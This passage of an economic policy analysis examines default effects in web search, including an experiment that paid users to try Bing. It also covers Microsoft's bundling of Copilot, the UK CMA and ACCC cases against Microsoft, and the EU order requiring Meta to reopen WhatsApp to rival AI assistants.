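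Mehta did not find that Google had used this freedom to give users worse results. He called its search engine the best in the industry and gave its engineers much of the credit. He did find that Google's service to advertisers had deteriorated. In a passage reproduced in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, he found that Google had given them less information in its reports and had stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad for searches related to the ones the advertiser chose. It had also raised ad prices well above the competitive level. The ruling is strong evidence that competition put little pressure on Google to improve its search results, but weak evidence that the results got worse.

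Google argued that people use it because it is better. It cited Mozilla's decision to make Yahoo the default in Firefox for American users in 2014. Many of those users switched back to Google, and Mozilla made Google the default again in 2017. Judge Mehta agreed that Google was better but thought the default still had a large effect. Bing handled about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. Some of those users may prefer Bing, but market shares alone cannot show how many.

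### Paying people to try Bing

An experiment can separate the two explanations. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited Americans who used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop from an online survey panel in March and April 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months, and 1,461 people stayed to the end. Before the experiment, 96 percent used Google. Microsoft supplied data for a separate part of the study. Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft's research arm, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

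One group of Google users had to choose a default search engine in a survey and were then shown how to set it. Only 1.2 percent chose Bing. If users stayed with Google only because changing the setting was a nuisance, many more should have switched.

Another group was offered money to use Bing for two weeks. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share of the group's searches to 31 percent, $10 raised it to 64 percent, and $25 raised it to 74 percent. Many people evidently didn't care much which search engine they used, but about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25.

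After the two weeks, these participants had to choose again, this time without payment. Of those who had switched for $10, 33 percent kept Bing. They differed from the people in the active-choice group mainly in having used it. When the economists later asked some of those who stayed why they had done so, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. (They could give more than one reason.)

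The third group got $10 to make Bing their default for only two days, and 81 percent accepted. Nobody reminded them to switch back afterward. Among those who had complied, Bing's share was still 66 percent after a week and 46 percent after two months. When asked why they still used it, 38 percent said they wanted to, while 42 percent had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

By contrast, when people who started with Bing had to choose, 14 percent moved to Google. Trying Google for two weeks made no measurable difference to how many stayed with it, seemingly because they already knew what it was like. This group had only 65 people, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that Mehta's comparison with Edge overstates the power of the default. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google has 22 percent of searches on Edge and would have 34 percent if every user had to choose.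 Most people who use Bing there would apparently choose it anyway, often because Microsoft gives them reward points for searching.

### What happened when results got worse

The experiment also included a test much like Google's own. Allcott and colleagues offered some people $10 to use Bing, and for half of them the extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page, putting the most relevant links at the bottom. Clicks on the top link fell from about 24 percent of searches to 8 percent. Users noticed, and rated Bing lower than the other participants did. Yet Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The true effect could also be as large as 9 points, so the experiment doesn't prove that users ignore quality.

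Clicks on advertisements roughly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.6 percent of searches. This supports the suspicion that a search company's revenue is a poor measure of how well it serves its users, and the company may even earn more for a while by serving them badly.

Before trying Bing, Google users expected its links to be almost as bad as the reversed ones were. Bing would therefore have gained little by improving its results, because the people it hoped to attract would not have found out. In terms of the earlier investment example, a default can reduce both the share of users who compare products and the share of those who can observe the difference.

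### How much each reason matters

To separate the reasons for staying, the economists fitted a model to the results. In simplified form, the share of users who leave the default is

(1 − φ) · S(*d* − *c*)

where φ is the share who never reconsider their choice, *d* is how much better or worse the alternative seems to be, and *c* is the cost of switching. *S* is the share of attentive users whose personal tastes then favour the alternative.

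The estimated switching cost is effectively zero, at less than half a cent per two-week period. Inattention matters much more, and its parameter, φ, is 34 percent. Beliefs about Bing also matter a great deal. The typical Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it, and $2.99 afterward. That 21-cent difference changes many users' choices because so many are nearly indifferent between Bing and Google.

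The following table shows the model's predictions for the US desktop market under several policies. The last column is the change in the value of search to the average user, in dollars a year.

| Situation | Google's share | Change for users |
|---|---|---|
| As things were | 88.9% | – |
| Chrome users must choose at installation | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
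| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users must choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Everyone is attentive and well informed, and switching is free | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

If Bing became the default on Chrome, the 34 percent of users who never reconsider their default would stay with it. About 18 percent of the other 66 percent would prefer Bing after trying it, adding 12 percent of all users and bringing Bing's share to 46 percent. Users would lose so much in this case because many of those who never reconsider strongly prefer Google.

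Google keeps three-quarters of the market even in the ideal case in the last row, so real preference explains most of its share. The other causes account for about 13 points. The gain of $5.92 comes almost entirely from Edge users who would be happier with Google. Chrome users gain only 61 cents a year, so by this measure Google's default costs them very little.

The model compares the search engines as they were in 2024. It leaves out how much both might have improved if Google had been at greater risk of losing users, and the case against defaults depends mainly on that possible improvement. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024), a theoretical analysis, finds that a dominant company's default discourages weaker rivals from entering and investing when it covers a large share of users. A default that covers few users, especially one belonging to a weaker company,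 can encourage entry and investment.

The data-sharing result conflicts with Mehta's finding that rivals needed far more user data to compete. The economists estimate that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which users click the top result from 23.5 to just 24.8 percent. They call this part of their work speculative. It relies on search terms that were new to Bing, and it measures only the gain from more searches and clicks, not the savings from spreading the fixed cost of indexing the web over more users.

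The experiment has other limits. It left out phones, where changing a default may be harder, and computers that employers manage. Its participants were younger and better educated than most Americans, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch search engines for $10.

### Choice screens on Android phones

Governments have tried some of these policies on phones. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared the results in Russia, Turkey and the European Economic Area (EEA). Google's share fell by more than 10 percentage points in both Russia and Turkey, but by less than 1 point in the EEA.

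After a settlement in 2017, an update to Chrome showed Android users in Russia a choice screen with Google and two Russian companies, Yandex and Mail.ru. Yandex already had about half of the Russian search market, according to Fortune's *Google Is Suggesting Other Search Engines for Russian Android Users* (2017). People who saw the screen probably knew both Google and Yandex well.

In Europe, the choice screen followed a €4.34 billion fine that the European Commission imposed in 2018 over Google's terms for Android. From April 2019, Android users saw a list of five search apps and another of five browsers when they first opened Google's app store after an update. They could install as many as they liked, but Decarolis and colleagues note that these were added to the apps already on the phone. In 2020 Google moved the choice to the setup of new phones and made competitors bid for places on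 the list, a charge it dropped in 2021. Most of the alternatives were little known, and none was nearly as popular as Yandex was in Russia.

Turkey's competition authority stopped Google from requiring phone makers to make it the default search engine, which allowed them to ship phones with Yandex as the default instead. This policy could work on people who never look at their settings, as the two-day default did in the American experiment.

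The exact size of these effects is uncertain. An earlier version of the research, summarised on VoxEU, estimated the fall in Russia at 7 points. But the contrast with Europe appears in both versions and fits the American finding that asking people to choose achieves little if they have never used the alternatives. That finding also helps explain why the 2010 browser choice screen could bring Firefox so many downloads, since nearly a third of users already had it by then.

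Policies that win users for a weaker company do not necessarily make the market more competitive. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* argues, from theory, that giving a challenger some of the defaults can reduce rivalry and raise both companies' profits at users' expense. In the same analysis, choice screens benefit users at first but bring the weaker company too few users to learn and grow. Neither Decarolis and colleagues nor the American experiment measured whether search engines improved after users switched.

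### Which reasons apply to AI assistants

Mistaken beliefs about rivals probably work differently for assistants than for search engines. Google was both the default search engine and the one most people thought was best. Among AI assistants, the best known is ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, although no major phone or computer came with it as the default assistant. A platform owner that installs its own assistant may therefore be in Bing's position, with a product that people underestimate until they try it. As a small example, Google users in the American experiment who took the $10 rated Google's AI chat above Bing's beforehand, but rated Bing's slightly higher after two weeks.

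In such cases a default could help competition by showing people an alternative to the market leader. Hovenkamp's theory doesn't settle whether an assistant inside Windows or WhatsApp would help, because the assistant is a weaker company's product but also a default that reaches a very large share of users.

Trying an assistant can correct beliefs about how useful it is, but is much less likely to correct beliefs about its safety. People who spent two weeks with Bing also rated its privacy more favourably, by almost half a point on a scale from −2 to 2, although using a search engine reveals very little about what happens to personal data. The improvement was somewhat smaller among people who saw the results in reverse order, a change unrelated to privacy. That difference is only weakly significant, but it suggests that people judge qualities they cannot see, such as privacy, by visible ones,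 such as the quality of search results. A default assistant that writes good emails might seem safe because it is familiar and useful.

Inattention should carry over to assistants that act without waiting for a request, for example by putting a summary at the top of a mailbox. It may matter less when people open an assistant on purpose, because they have to decide where to ask their question, which they don't do when they search from the address bar. The one-third of search users who never reconsider their default is therefore a better guide to an assistant that runs automatically in a mail program than to one that users have to open.

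Real preferences may also be less stable for AI assistants than for search engines. Google has been the leading search engine for more than twenty years, while developers release new AI models every few months. Someone who disliked an assistant a year ago may have a badly outdated opinion of it, and won't discover the improvement without trying it again.

Of the reasons people keep a default, switching costs are the most likely to be larger for assistants than for search engines. A new search engine works as well on the first day as the old one did, apart from a little personalisation. An assistant may have months of conversations, saved preferences and connections to a user's files and calendar, and a replacement would start without them. At work, the employer often chooses the assistant. The estimate of less than half a cent is therefore far too low for an assistant someone has used for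 a year, though it may be about right for one they have just found on a new phone.

People can avoid switching costs by adding a second assistant instead of replacing the first. Few do this with search engines. In the American experiment, only 6.6 percent of participants made more than a tenth of their searches on an engine other than their default. Assistants differ more than search engines do, so someone might draft documents with the one in Word and write software with another. If many people did this, platform owners would have less to gain from tying, as in Choi and Jeon's model. Rivals would gain customers and revenue, but there would be less pressure on quality than if people gave both assistants the same task and compared the answers.

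## Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Windows

Microsoft has distributed Copilot much as it did Internet Explorer and Teams. It put the assistant into Windows 11 in September 2023, began selling a version to large companies in November, and started adding it to household Microsoft 365 subscriptions a year later. Like Internet Explorer in 1995, Copilot started behind a better-known product, ChatGPT, which had about 100 million weekly users by November 2023.

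### How Copilot arrives and how to refuse it

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, which differ in price and in how easily a customer can avoid them. The table gives US list prices.

| Where Copilot appears | Price | How to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | No extra charge | Uninstall the app |
| Microsoft 365 Personal and Family | Included since January 2025, when both plans went up by $3 a month | Switch it off in each program, which saves nothing, or move to a cheaper "Classic" plan |
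| Copilot Chat, for organisations | No extra charge with most subscriptions | An administrator can block it, which saves nothing |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, for organisations | $30 per user per month, or $21 for smaller companies | Don't buy it |
| Microsoft 365 E7, for large organisations | $99 per user per month, including Copilot | Buy a smaller suite, such as E5 |

Windows users can remove the Copilot app in less than a minute, but they are unlikely to overlook it. Since 2024 many new PCs have had a Copilot key, which opens the app unless the owner reassigns it. In autumn 2025 Microsoft announced that it would automatically install a second app, Microsoft 365 Copilot, on PCs that already had its office programs, though company administrators could opt out. Microsoft excluded the European Economic Area, where the Digital Markets Act restricts how it can use Windows to promote its other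 products.

Households on the standard plans pay for Copilot whether or not they use it. In the United States, the Personal plan rose from $6.99 to $9.99 a month and the Family plan from $9.99 to $12.99. Up to six people can share a Family plan, but only the person who pays for it gets Copilot. Microsoft offered only existing subscribers the Classic plans, which have no Copilot and keep the old prices, and warned that these plans would miss some new features.

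For organisations, the main difference is between the free and paid versions. The free version, Copilot Chat, answers questions mainly from the web and from whatever the user gives it. The paid version can also search the user's emails, meetings and files. Microsoft told the CMA in June 2026 that Copilot is an "admin-controlled and optional paid add-on", which accurately describes only the paid version. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) correctly objected that Microsoft gives Copilot Chat to nearly every business subscriber and uses it to lead them towards the paid product.

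The E7 package, on sale since May 2026, makes the paid version of Copilot harder to refuse. For $99, it combines the E5 suite ($60), Copilot ($30), a tool for managing AI agents ($15) and extra identity software ($12), which would cost $117 separately. A company that wants everything except Copilot pays $87, so adding Copilot costs only $12 more. A competing assistant therefore has to be a better buy than Copilot at $12 rather than $30. The effect is weaker for a company that wants only E5, because moving up to E7 would cost another $39.

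### Cheaper plans that subscribers did not see

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans in Australia and raised the annual price of Personal from A$109 to A$159 and of Family from A$139 to A$179. Its emails told existing subscribers that they would pay the new price at their next renewal unless they cancelled. Subscribers who began to cancel then discovered a third option, the Classic plan at the old price.

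The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers by leaving the cheaper Classic plan out of its messages. The following month, Microsoft apologised, acknowledged that it could have been clearer, and offered refunds to people who moved to the Classic plan. In June 2026, Italy opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had hidden cheaper plans, and the UK opened one on 29 July.

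These cases concern misleading sales, not foreclosure. Under consumer law, the regulator has to prove that Microsoft hid something that could have changed a buyer's decision, but not that Microsoft dominates a market or that any competitor lost customers. If Microsoft had mentioned the Classic plan in its first email, the complaint would have no basis, yet Copilot would still be in the standard plans and have the same distribution advantage over other assistants. Openly abolishing the cheaper plan would also have misled nobody, but it would have tied Copilot more strongly to the subscription.

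Hiding the plan may also have affected competition. It made a mixed bundle look like a pure one, so some households probably paid for Copilot only because they thought they had to. They would then subscribe to another assistant only if it was worth its full price on top of what they already paid. But a regulator can win any of these cases without showing that competition was affected.

### The UK investigation of Microsoft's business software

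The CMA's inquiry into whether Microsoft has strategic market status is about competition and considers only customers that are organisations. It began on 14 May 2026 and covers office suites, PC operating systems, server operating systems, databases and security tools. The CMA estimates that 20 to 30 million people in UK organisations use Microsoft's office software, and that 15 to 25 million have a package that includes Windows. It may treat all five kinds of software as a single activity because customers use them together and Microsoft markets them together.

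The CMA's investigation initially covered the Copilot features in Outlook, Word and Excel and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, but the CMA left open how far it would include Microsoft's other AI products. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing wants the designation to cover Microsoft 365 Copilot. The anonymous AI provider wants the CMA to define the covered AI by what it does or by its access to work data, regardless of where the user opens it. Otherwise, Microsoft could avoid a rule about Copilot in Word by moving the same assistant to another window.

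Two of the four concerns the CMA set out are leveraging and interoperability. Leveraging is the use of power over business software to gain an advantage in neighbouring markets. The CMA is mainly concerned about cloud computing, because an earlier inquiry found that Microsoft's licensing terms harmed competition between cloud providers. The interoperability concern is that Microsoft's products may share data more fully with each other than with other companies' products. If so, customers may be able to buy a competing product but not get full use from it.

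The third concern is bundling, and the CMA mentions new AI tools that a company adds to packages customers already buy. It wants customers to be able to choose an alternative "without any commercial penalty", which is a demanding standard because any discount on a package penalises people who want only part of it. The fourth is steering people through defaults and screen design. The CMA's examples include a prominent button and extra steps to reach another company's tool. It adds that AI features that learn from use become more valuable the longer someone keeps them, so an early default could have a lasting effect.

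On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft and published a roadmap of possible interventions. It also released customer research and an analysis of Microsoft's profits, according to its official case page, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). Salvador (2026) reports in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that the proposal covers products used by more than a million UK businesses and public bodies.

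The CMA provisionally concluded that Microsoft has a strong position in all five areas, and attributed this to the difficulty of switching. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that the CMA blames both Microsoft's commercial practices and the advantages of integration. These advantages are awkward for a regulator because customers who stay for products that work well together are getting something they value, even if the same integration keeps competitors out.

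*Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other providers have a "level playing field". The CMA's roadmap also lists cloud licensing, interoperability, communication tools and security software. The CMA has not found that Copilot forecloses other assistants.

The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) summarises the main positions. Google and the Open Cloud Coalition supported designation, and the coalition cited an estimate that Microsoft's licensing costs the UK public sector about £60 million a year. Microsoft replied that the scope was too broad and that the CMA was mistaking commercial success for entrenched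 power. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the legal deadline for a final decision.

Google sells a competing office suite, cloud service and assistant, so its support is unsurprising. The £60 million estimate, from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, concerns the cost of running Microsoft software on other companies' clouds and is not evidence about Copilot. In an earlier round of comments in June, 25 organisations backed designation (Adshead, 2026, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*). That number is weak evidence about the merits of designation, because competitors have the strongest reason to write in. Some customers also wrote in, including a parish council described in *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026).

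If the CMA designates Microsoft, it may accept voluntary promises instead of imposing rules, which it says can bring benefits sooner. The anonymous provider wants binding rules, partly because Microsoft broke its promise to show European users a browser choice screen. It also argues that Microsoft would gain from any delay while the AI market is changing quickly. The Media Player remedy lends that argument some support, because it came six years after Microsoft began including the player.

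### Inquiries in Germany and the United States

In September 2024, Germany's competition authority determined that Microsoft has "paramount significance for competition across markets", a status that allows the authority to prohibit certain conduct by the company. The CMA notes that the decision took account of Microsoft's use of AI and the cloud to strengthen the connections between its products.

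In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency had sent several of Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information about licensing and the bundling of AI, security and identity software with Windows and Office. The inquiry shows that American officials share some of the CMA's concerns, but the FTC generally keeps its evidence confidential unless it sues or settles, so outsiders cannot tell from the inquiry whether those concerns are justified.

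### What a rival assistant can reach

The most important factual dispute is about access to a customer's work. An assistant can't prepare someone for a meeting without the emails, documents and earlier discussions that led to it. In many organisations, nearly all of these are in Microsoft's systems. The anonymous provider cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77 percent of the market for online office software.

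Microsoft says its systems are open. Its marketplace offers thousands of add-ins, and customers can connect AI products from Google, Anthropic and others through "the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses". (An API lets one program make requests of another.) Microsoft also supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI systems to data and tools. It argues that openness is in its own interest because customers want software that works with everything else they own.

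According to the anonymous provider, however, the ordinary interfaces don't give rivals the access Copilot has when an assistant needs to reason about Teams meetings, handle protected files or see what a user has open in an Office program. Copilot uses a system called Work IQ, which combines information about an organisation's people, documents and communications. Microsoft offers other companies' AI agents some access to Work IQ, but often only if the customer has a Copilot licence.

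An example shows why that condition matters. Suppose Copilot is worth $45 per employee per month to a company, a rival's assistant with equally good access is worth $55, and each costs $30. The company gains $15 from Copilot or $25 from the rival, so it picks the rival. If poorer access reduces the rival's value to $40, the gain falls to $10 and the company picks Copilot, even though the rival's assistant is better when access is equal. If the rival gets full access only when the company also buys Copilot, the company pays $60 for both, and the pair must be worth more than $75 for the company to prefer it to Copilot alone.

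Both sides could be partly right. Microsoft may use the same interfaces as other companies for most purposes but have better access for the few that matter most to an assistant. The CMA could check by giving Copilot and a competing assistant the same tasks and permissions, then comparing what information each can retrieve. Counting add-ins wouldn't answer this, because an add-in can be available and still do much less than Copilot.

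The anonymous provider proposes that Microsoft's own AI products should use only publicly available interfaces. Any defect in these interfaces would then also make Copilot worse, so Microsoft would want to fix it. This rule is easier to enforce than a duty to treat competitors fairly, because the regulator doesn't have to judge each request for access. But it could slow development, since Microsoft would have to prepare an interface for outsiders before using it in a new feature.

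Even with access to data, rival products would be less visible than Copilot. Another company can build an add-in for Word, but it can't get the same place on the screen or become the default. The provider wants the CMA to prohibit this favouritism too. Such a rule could require a choice screen, or leave users with no assistant until they picked one. Some people would then never start using AI at work, and whether that is a loss depends on how good the assistant is.

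### The case that Copilot has too little power to matter

Microsoft denies that adding Copilot to its software restricts competition. Google, Amazon and Salesforce also build AI into products their customers already have, and Microsoft says any company must do so to stay competitive. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point about browsers in operating systems. This argument helps explain why Copilot is in Word, but not why a competitor's customers should need a Copilot licence to get full access to their own work.

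The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, also wants a narrower investigation. ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) argues that Copilot lacks substantial market power because it competes with Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. That is a good reason not to treat Copilot itself as dominant, but tying theory concerns power over the tying product, which here is the office suite. Internet Explorer, for example, had very few users when Microsoft first tied it to Windows.

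Copilot's low uptake counts against the claim that the tie has already done much damage. In January 2026, more than two years after the business version went on sale, Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats and over 450 million paid seats for its business suites. Only about one seat in thirty had the paid assistant. The number has probably grown since, but even if it had tripled, nine seats in ten would still lack it.

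By the same measure, though, Copilot led its competitors. OpenAI had about 7 million workplace seats in November 2025, and Google reported 8 million for Gemini Enterprise in February 2026. The figures cover different products and dates, so the ranking is approximate. Microsoft's existing contracts and sales staff may well have helped it persuade companies to buy a product that many of their employees would not have chosen.

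Far fewer people actually use Copilot than ChatGPT or Gemini. Microsoft told the CMA that ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users in 2026 and that Gemini had over 900 million monthly users. In October 2025 Microsoft counted 150 million monthly users across all its Copilot products, including those for programmers and security staff. ChatGPT then had more than five times that many users every week, although Windows ran on more than a billion PCs.

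Most people counted in the ChatGPT and Gemini totals don't use them for work, so Microsoft's comparison is weaker evidence about business software than it appears. Gemini's growth shows that Copilot has a strong competitor, but Google also promotes Gemini through its own products, so ChatGPT is better evidence that an assistant can succeed without defaults. Anthropic's Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT or Gemini, but it had more than 300,000 business customers by autumn 2025.

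Surveys of people who have several assistants come closer to measuring preference. The research firm Recon Analytics found that the share of American AI subscribers who used Copilot as their main assistant fell from 18.8 percent in July 2025 to 11.5 percent in January 2026. Among workers who could use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, only about 8 percent preferred Copilot. If inattention kept people with Copilot as strongly as it keeps some searchers with Google, that share should have been higher. People have to choose to open an assistant, and many seem to choose one other than Copilot.

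These numbers make it implausible that Copilot has driven ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini out of the market or is about to. In Whinston's model, a tie excludes a competitor by leaving it too few customers to cover its fixed costs, and companies with hundreds of millions of users elsewhere are in little danger of that. Smaller companies that make assistants only for office work are at greater risk, since most of their potential customers already have Copilot Chat.

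The effect on large competitors could also come later. The anonymous provider cites the European Commission's reasoning about Teams, that customers often started with several products but eventually settled on one, usually the one they had already paid for. An employer that now pays for both ChatGPT and Copilot might cancel one to save money. If only Copilot had full access to the company's files, the employer could reasonably keep it even if staff preferred ChatGPT. Falling use of rivals inside companies that buy E7 would be a warning sign, and more informative than worldwide user numbers.

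### Claude inside Copilot

In September 2025 Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude models in parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which until then had relied mainly on models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a large stake. In January 2026 it turned Claude on by default for most business customers, except in the UK and the European Union, where administrators had to enable it. Microsoft later used Anthropic's technology for Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks.

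Offering Claude in Copilot alongside OpenAI's models fits the Chicago argument that a platform owner gains from better complements. If Claude is better than OpenAI's models at making a spreadsheet, Microsoft can charge more for Copilot by including it. Inclusion also lets AI developers reach Office users without persuading each company to install a separate assistant. Microsoft therefore looks less likely to foreclose rival AI models than rival assistants.

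A developer that supplies models for Copilot is still in a weaker position than one with its own customers. Microsoft decides which models to offer, for which tasks and how prominently, and it can replace them. It also deals directly with users and learns which answers were useful. Anthropic may earn money whenever Copilot uses Claude, but Microsoft still compares Copilot in its marketing with Claude Enterprise, the assistant that Anthropic sells directly to companies. As with browsers, the long-term threat to Microsoft is a product that people open first and use to reach everything else, and letting Claude work inside Copilot does not create one.

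### Quality and security

Microsoft could have relied on OpenAI's models alone, so its adoption of Claude suggests that it was under pressure to improve Copilot despite its distribution advantage. It told the CMA that it had released more than 1,100 new features in a year across Microsoft 365, its security products, Copilot and SharePoint. A count of features is a poor measure of quality, but Copilot has clearly not stagnated as Internet Explorer did after 2001. In March 2026, after complaints from Windows users, Microsoft said it would remove some Copilot buttons from programs such as Notepad and Photos.

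Early trials in the British government found Copilot useful for some tasks but not for others. About 20,000 civil servants who used it for three months in late 2024 reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found that people using Copilot summarised documents faster and better than people without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no firm evidence of higher overall productivity. Copilot has changed a great deal since then. Neither trial compared it with another assistant, so they can't show whether departments would have done better with a different one.

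The anonymous provider fears that Microsoft's advantages will discourage others from innovating. It relies again on the Teams decision, in which the European Commission reasoned that tying had led competitors to limit their investment while Teams remained "shielded from competition". Because the case ended in a settlement, the Commission never had to prove this effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have continued to invest heavily in assistants for office work. Any loss of investment is more likely among small specialists, and the provider gives no figures for them.

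Microsoft's position may also give it data that its competitors can't get. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub, the code-sharing site Microsoft owns, has trained AI models on what people type into the individual versions of GitHub Copilot and on the code it suggests, unless they opt out. The provider says this data does not appear to be available to others on equal terms. Training on it could improve Microsoft's product while making it harder for competitors to catch up. That would harm competition without lowering quality, at least in the short run.

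Security complicates the demand for equal access. Microsoft says an advantage of Work IQ is that the information stays within the customer's own "security boundary". If another company's assistant can read the same mailboxes and meeting records, an attacker has more systems through which they might reach them. The provider accepts that a user's permissions should limit what any assistant can see, and asks only that the rules for its products be equivalent to those for Copilot. A regulator could require that without admitting every assistant, by setting security conditions that Copilot must also meet. Researchers have found flaws in Copilot itself that could have exposed customers' data, so excluding competitors would not be enough to keep the data safe.

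The CMA also wants UK organisations to be more resilient by not depending too heavily on one supplier, particularly for AI. More choice between assistants would only partly help. An organisation that replaced Copilot with ChatGPT or Claude could still be using a model that Copilot runs on, and might still keep its email, documents and login system with Microsoft.

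## Meta AI in WhatsApp

Microsoft's competitors complain that their assistants can access less of a customer's work than Copilot can. Meta went further and temporarily shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp altogether, seven months after adding its own assistant, Meta AI, to the app in Europe.

Meta added Meta AI to WhatsApp and excluded its rivals in separate steps. In March 2025 European users began to see a round blue button in WhatsApp that opened Meta AI. They could ignore the button but not remove it. Like Windows Media Player in Windows, Meta AI came with a product people already had, and they could still use a competing assistant. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms for businesses so that other companies could no longer offer general-purpose assistants in WhatsApp. Letting users delete Meta AI would not bring those rivals back, and if they did return, Meta AI would still have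 the only permanent button.

Davies and Iskander (2025), in *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?*, considered the blue circle soon after it appeared. They thought a claim that Meta was favouring its own assistant would be stronger if competing assistants also worked inside WhatsApp. Several did, including ChatGPT, but Davies and Iskander knew of none. That two competition lawyers had missed them suggests Meta AI was much easier to find.

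### How a rival assistant works inside WhatsApp

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline might use it to answer questions about a delayed flight. AI assistants use the same interface. The user sends a question to the assistant's phone number, WhatsApp passes it to the developer's servers, an AI model writes an answer, and the developer sends it back as an ordinary message. The user doesn't have to install anything. Developers can send these replies, which Meta calls service messages, only within 24 hours of the user's last message.

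Meta opened the interface to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, according to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026). The start-up Luzia launched its assistant on WhatsApp in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, these providers paid nothing for their assistants' replies.

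These versions were not always as good as the developers' own apps. Gruber (2025) found that ChatGPT was noticeably slower in WhatsApp and ran on an older model. He thought it could be useful on flights where the free Wi-Fi only allows messaging, and in countries where mobile networks don't count WhatsApp towards a customer's data limit.

The new terms barred AI developers from the interface if an assistant was the main thing they offered through it. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers' questions. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to assistants already in WhatsApp. OpenAI told its WhatsApp users to move to the ChatGPT app, and Microsoft announced that it would withdraw Copilot too. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT in WhatsApp by then, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

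### From Italy to Brussels

The Italian Competition Authority was already investigating Meta over the addition of Meta AI to WhatsApp when the terms changed. It had opened the case in July 2025 because it suspected that Meta was imposing the assistant on users instead of winning them on its merits. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes how the authority then widened the case to include the ban. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy until the investigation was over. Meta called the decision "flawed" and said it would appeal, as Ferrari, Hirst and Crofts (2025) report in *WhatsApp ordered to suspend policy on AI chatbots in Italy*.

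Meta exempted Italy from the new terms but went ahead with them elsewhere. On 12 January 2026, three days before existing assistants had to leave WhatsApp, Brazil's competition authority also ordered Meta to suspend the terms, following a complaint from the assistant developers Luzia and Zapia. TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law* covers both countries.

The European Commission had opened an investigation on 4 December 2025, after complaints from small developers including the Interaction Company, which makes the assistant Poke. Unlike the Italian case, the EU case is about the ban, not the blue circle. In February 2026 the Commission sent Meta its objections and said it intended to order a temporary remedy. Meta replied on 2 March and two days later replaced the ban with a fee of €0.0490 to €0.1323 per reply, depending on the user's country.

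In April the Commission told Meta that the fee seemed to exclude rivals just as the ban had. Meta then offered rivals a month of free access from 13 May while the two sides discussed a settlement. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free replies, within five working days. The free month was still running, so in practice the order stopped Meta from ending free access when the month was over.

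The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties to force it to comply.

### An order before the verdict

Interim measures, or temporary orders, are rare in EU competition law. The European Commission's last such order before the one against Meta was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, as its competition chief said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* reported that the Meta order was the first in 17 years, probably because a Commission press release from the same day as the remarks, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), misdated the Broadcom order to 2009.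 The press release correctly describes the Meta order as only the second under the current procedural rules, which date from 2003. An order against the data company IMS Health in 2001 was made under older rules.

To impose interim measures, the Commission must show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It found that WhatsApp had, at first sight, dominated the market for consumer communication apps in the European Economic Area (EEA) since at least January 2023. It also found that Meta had abused this position by closing an interface that it had built for other companies and already let them use.

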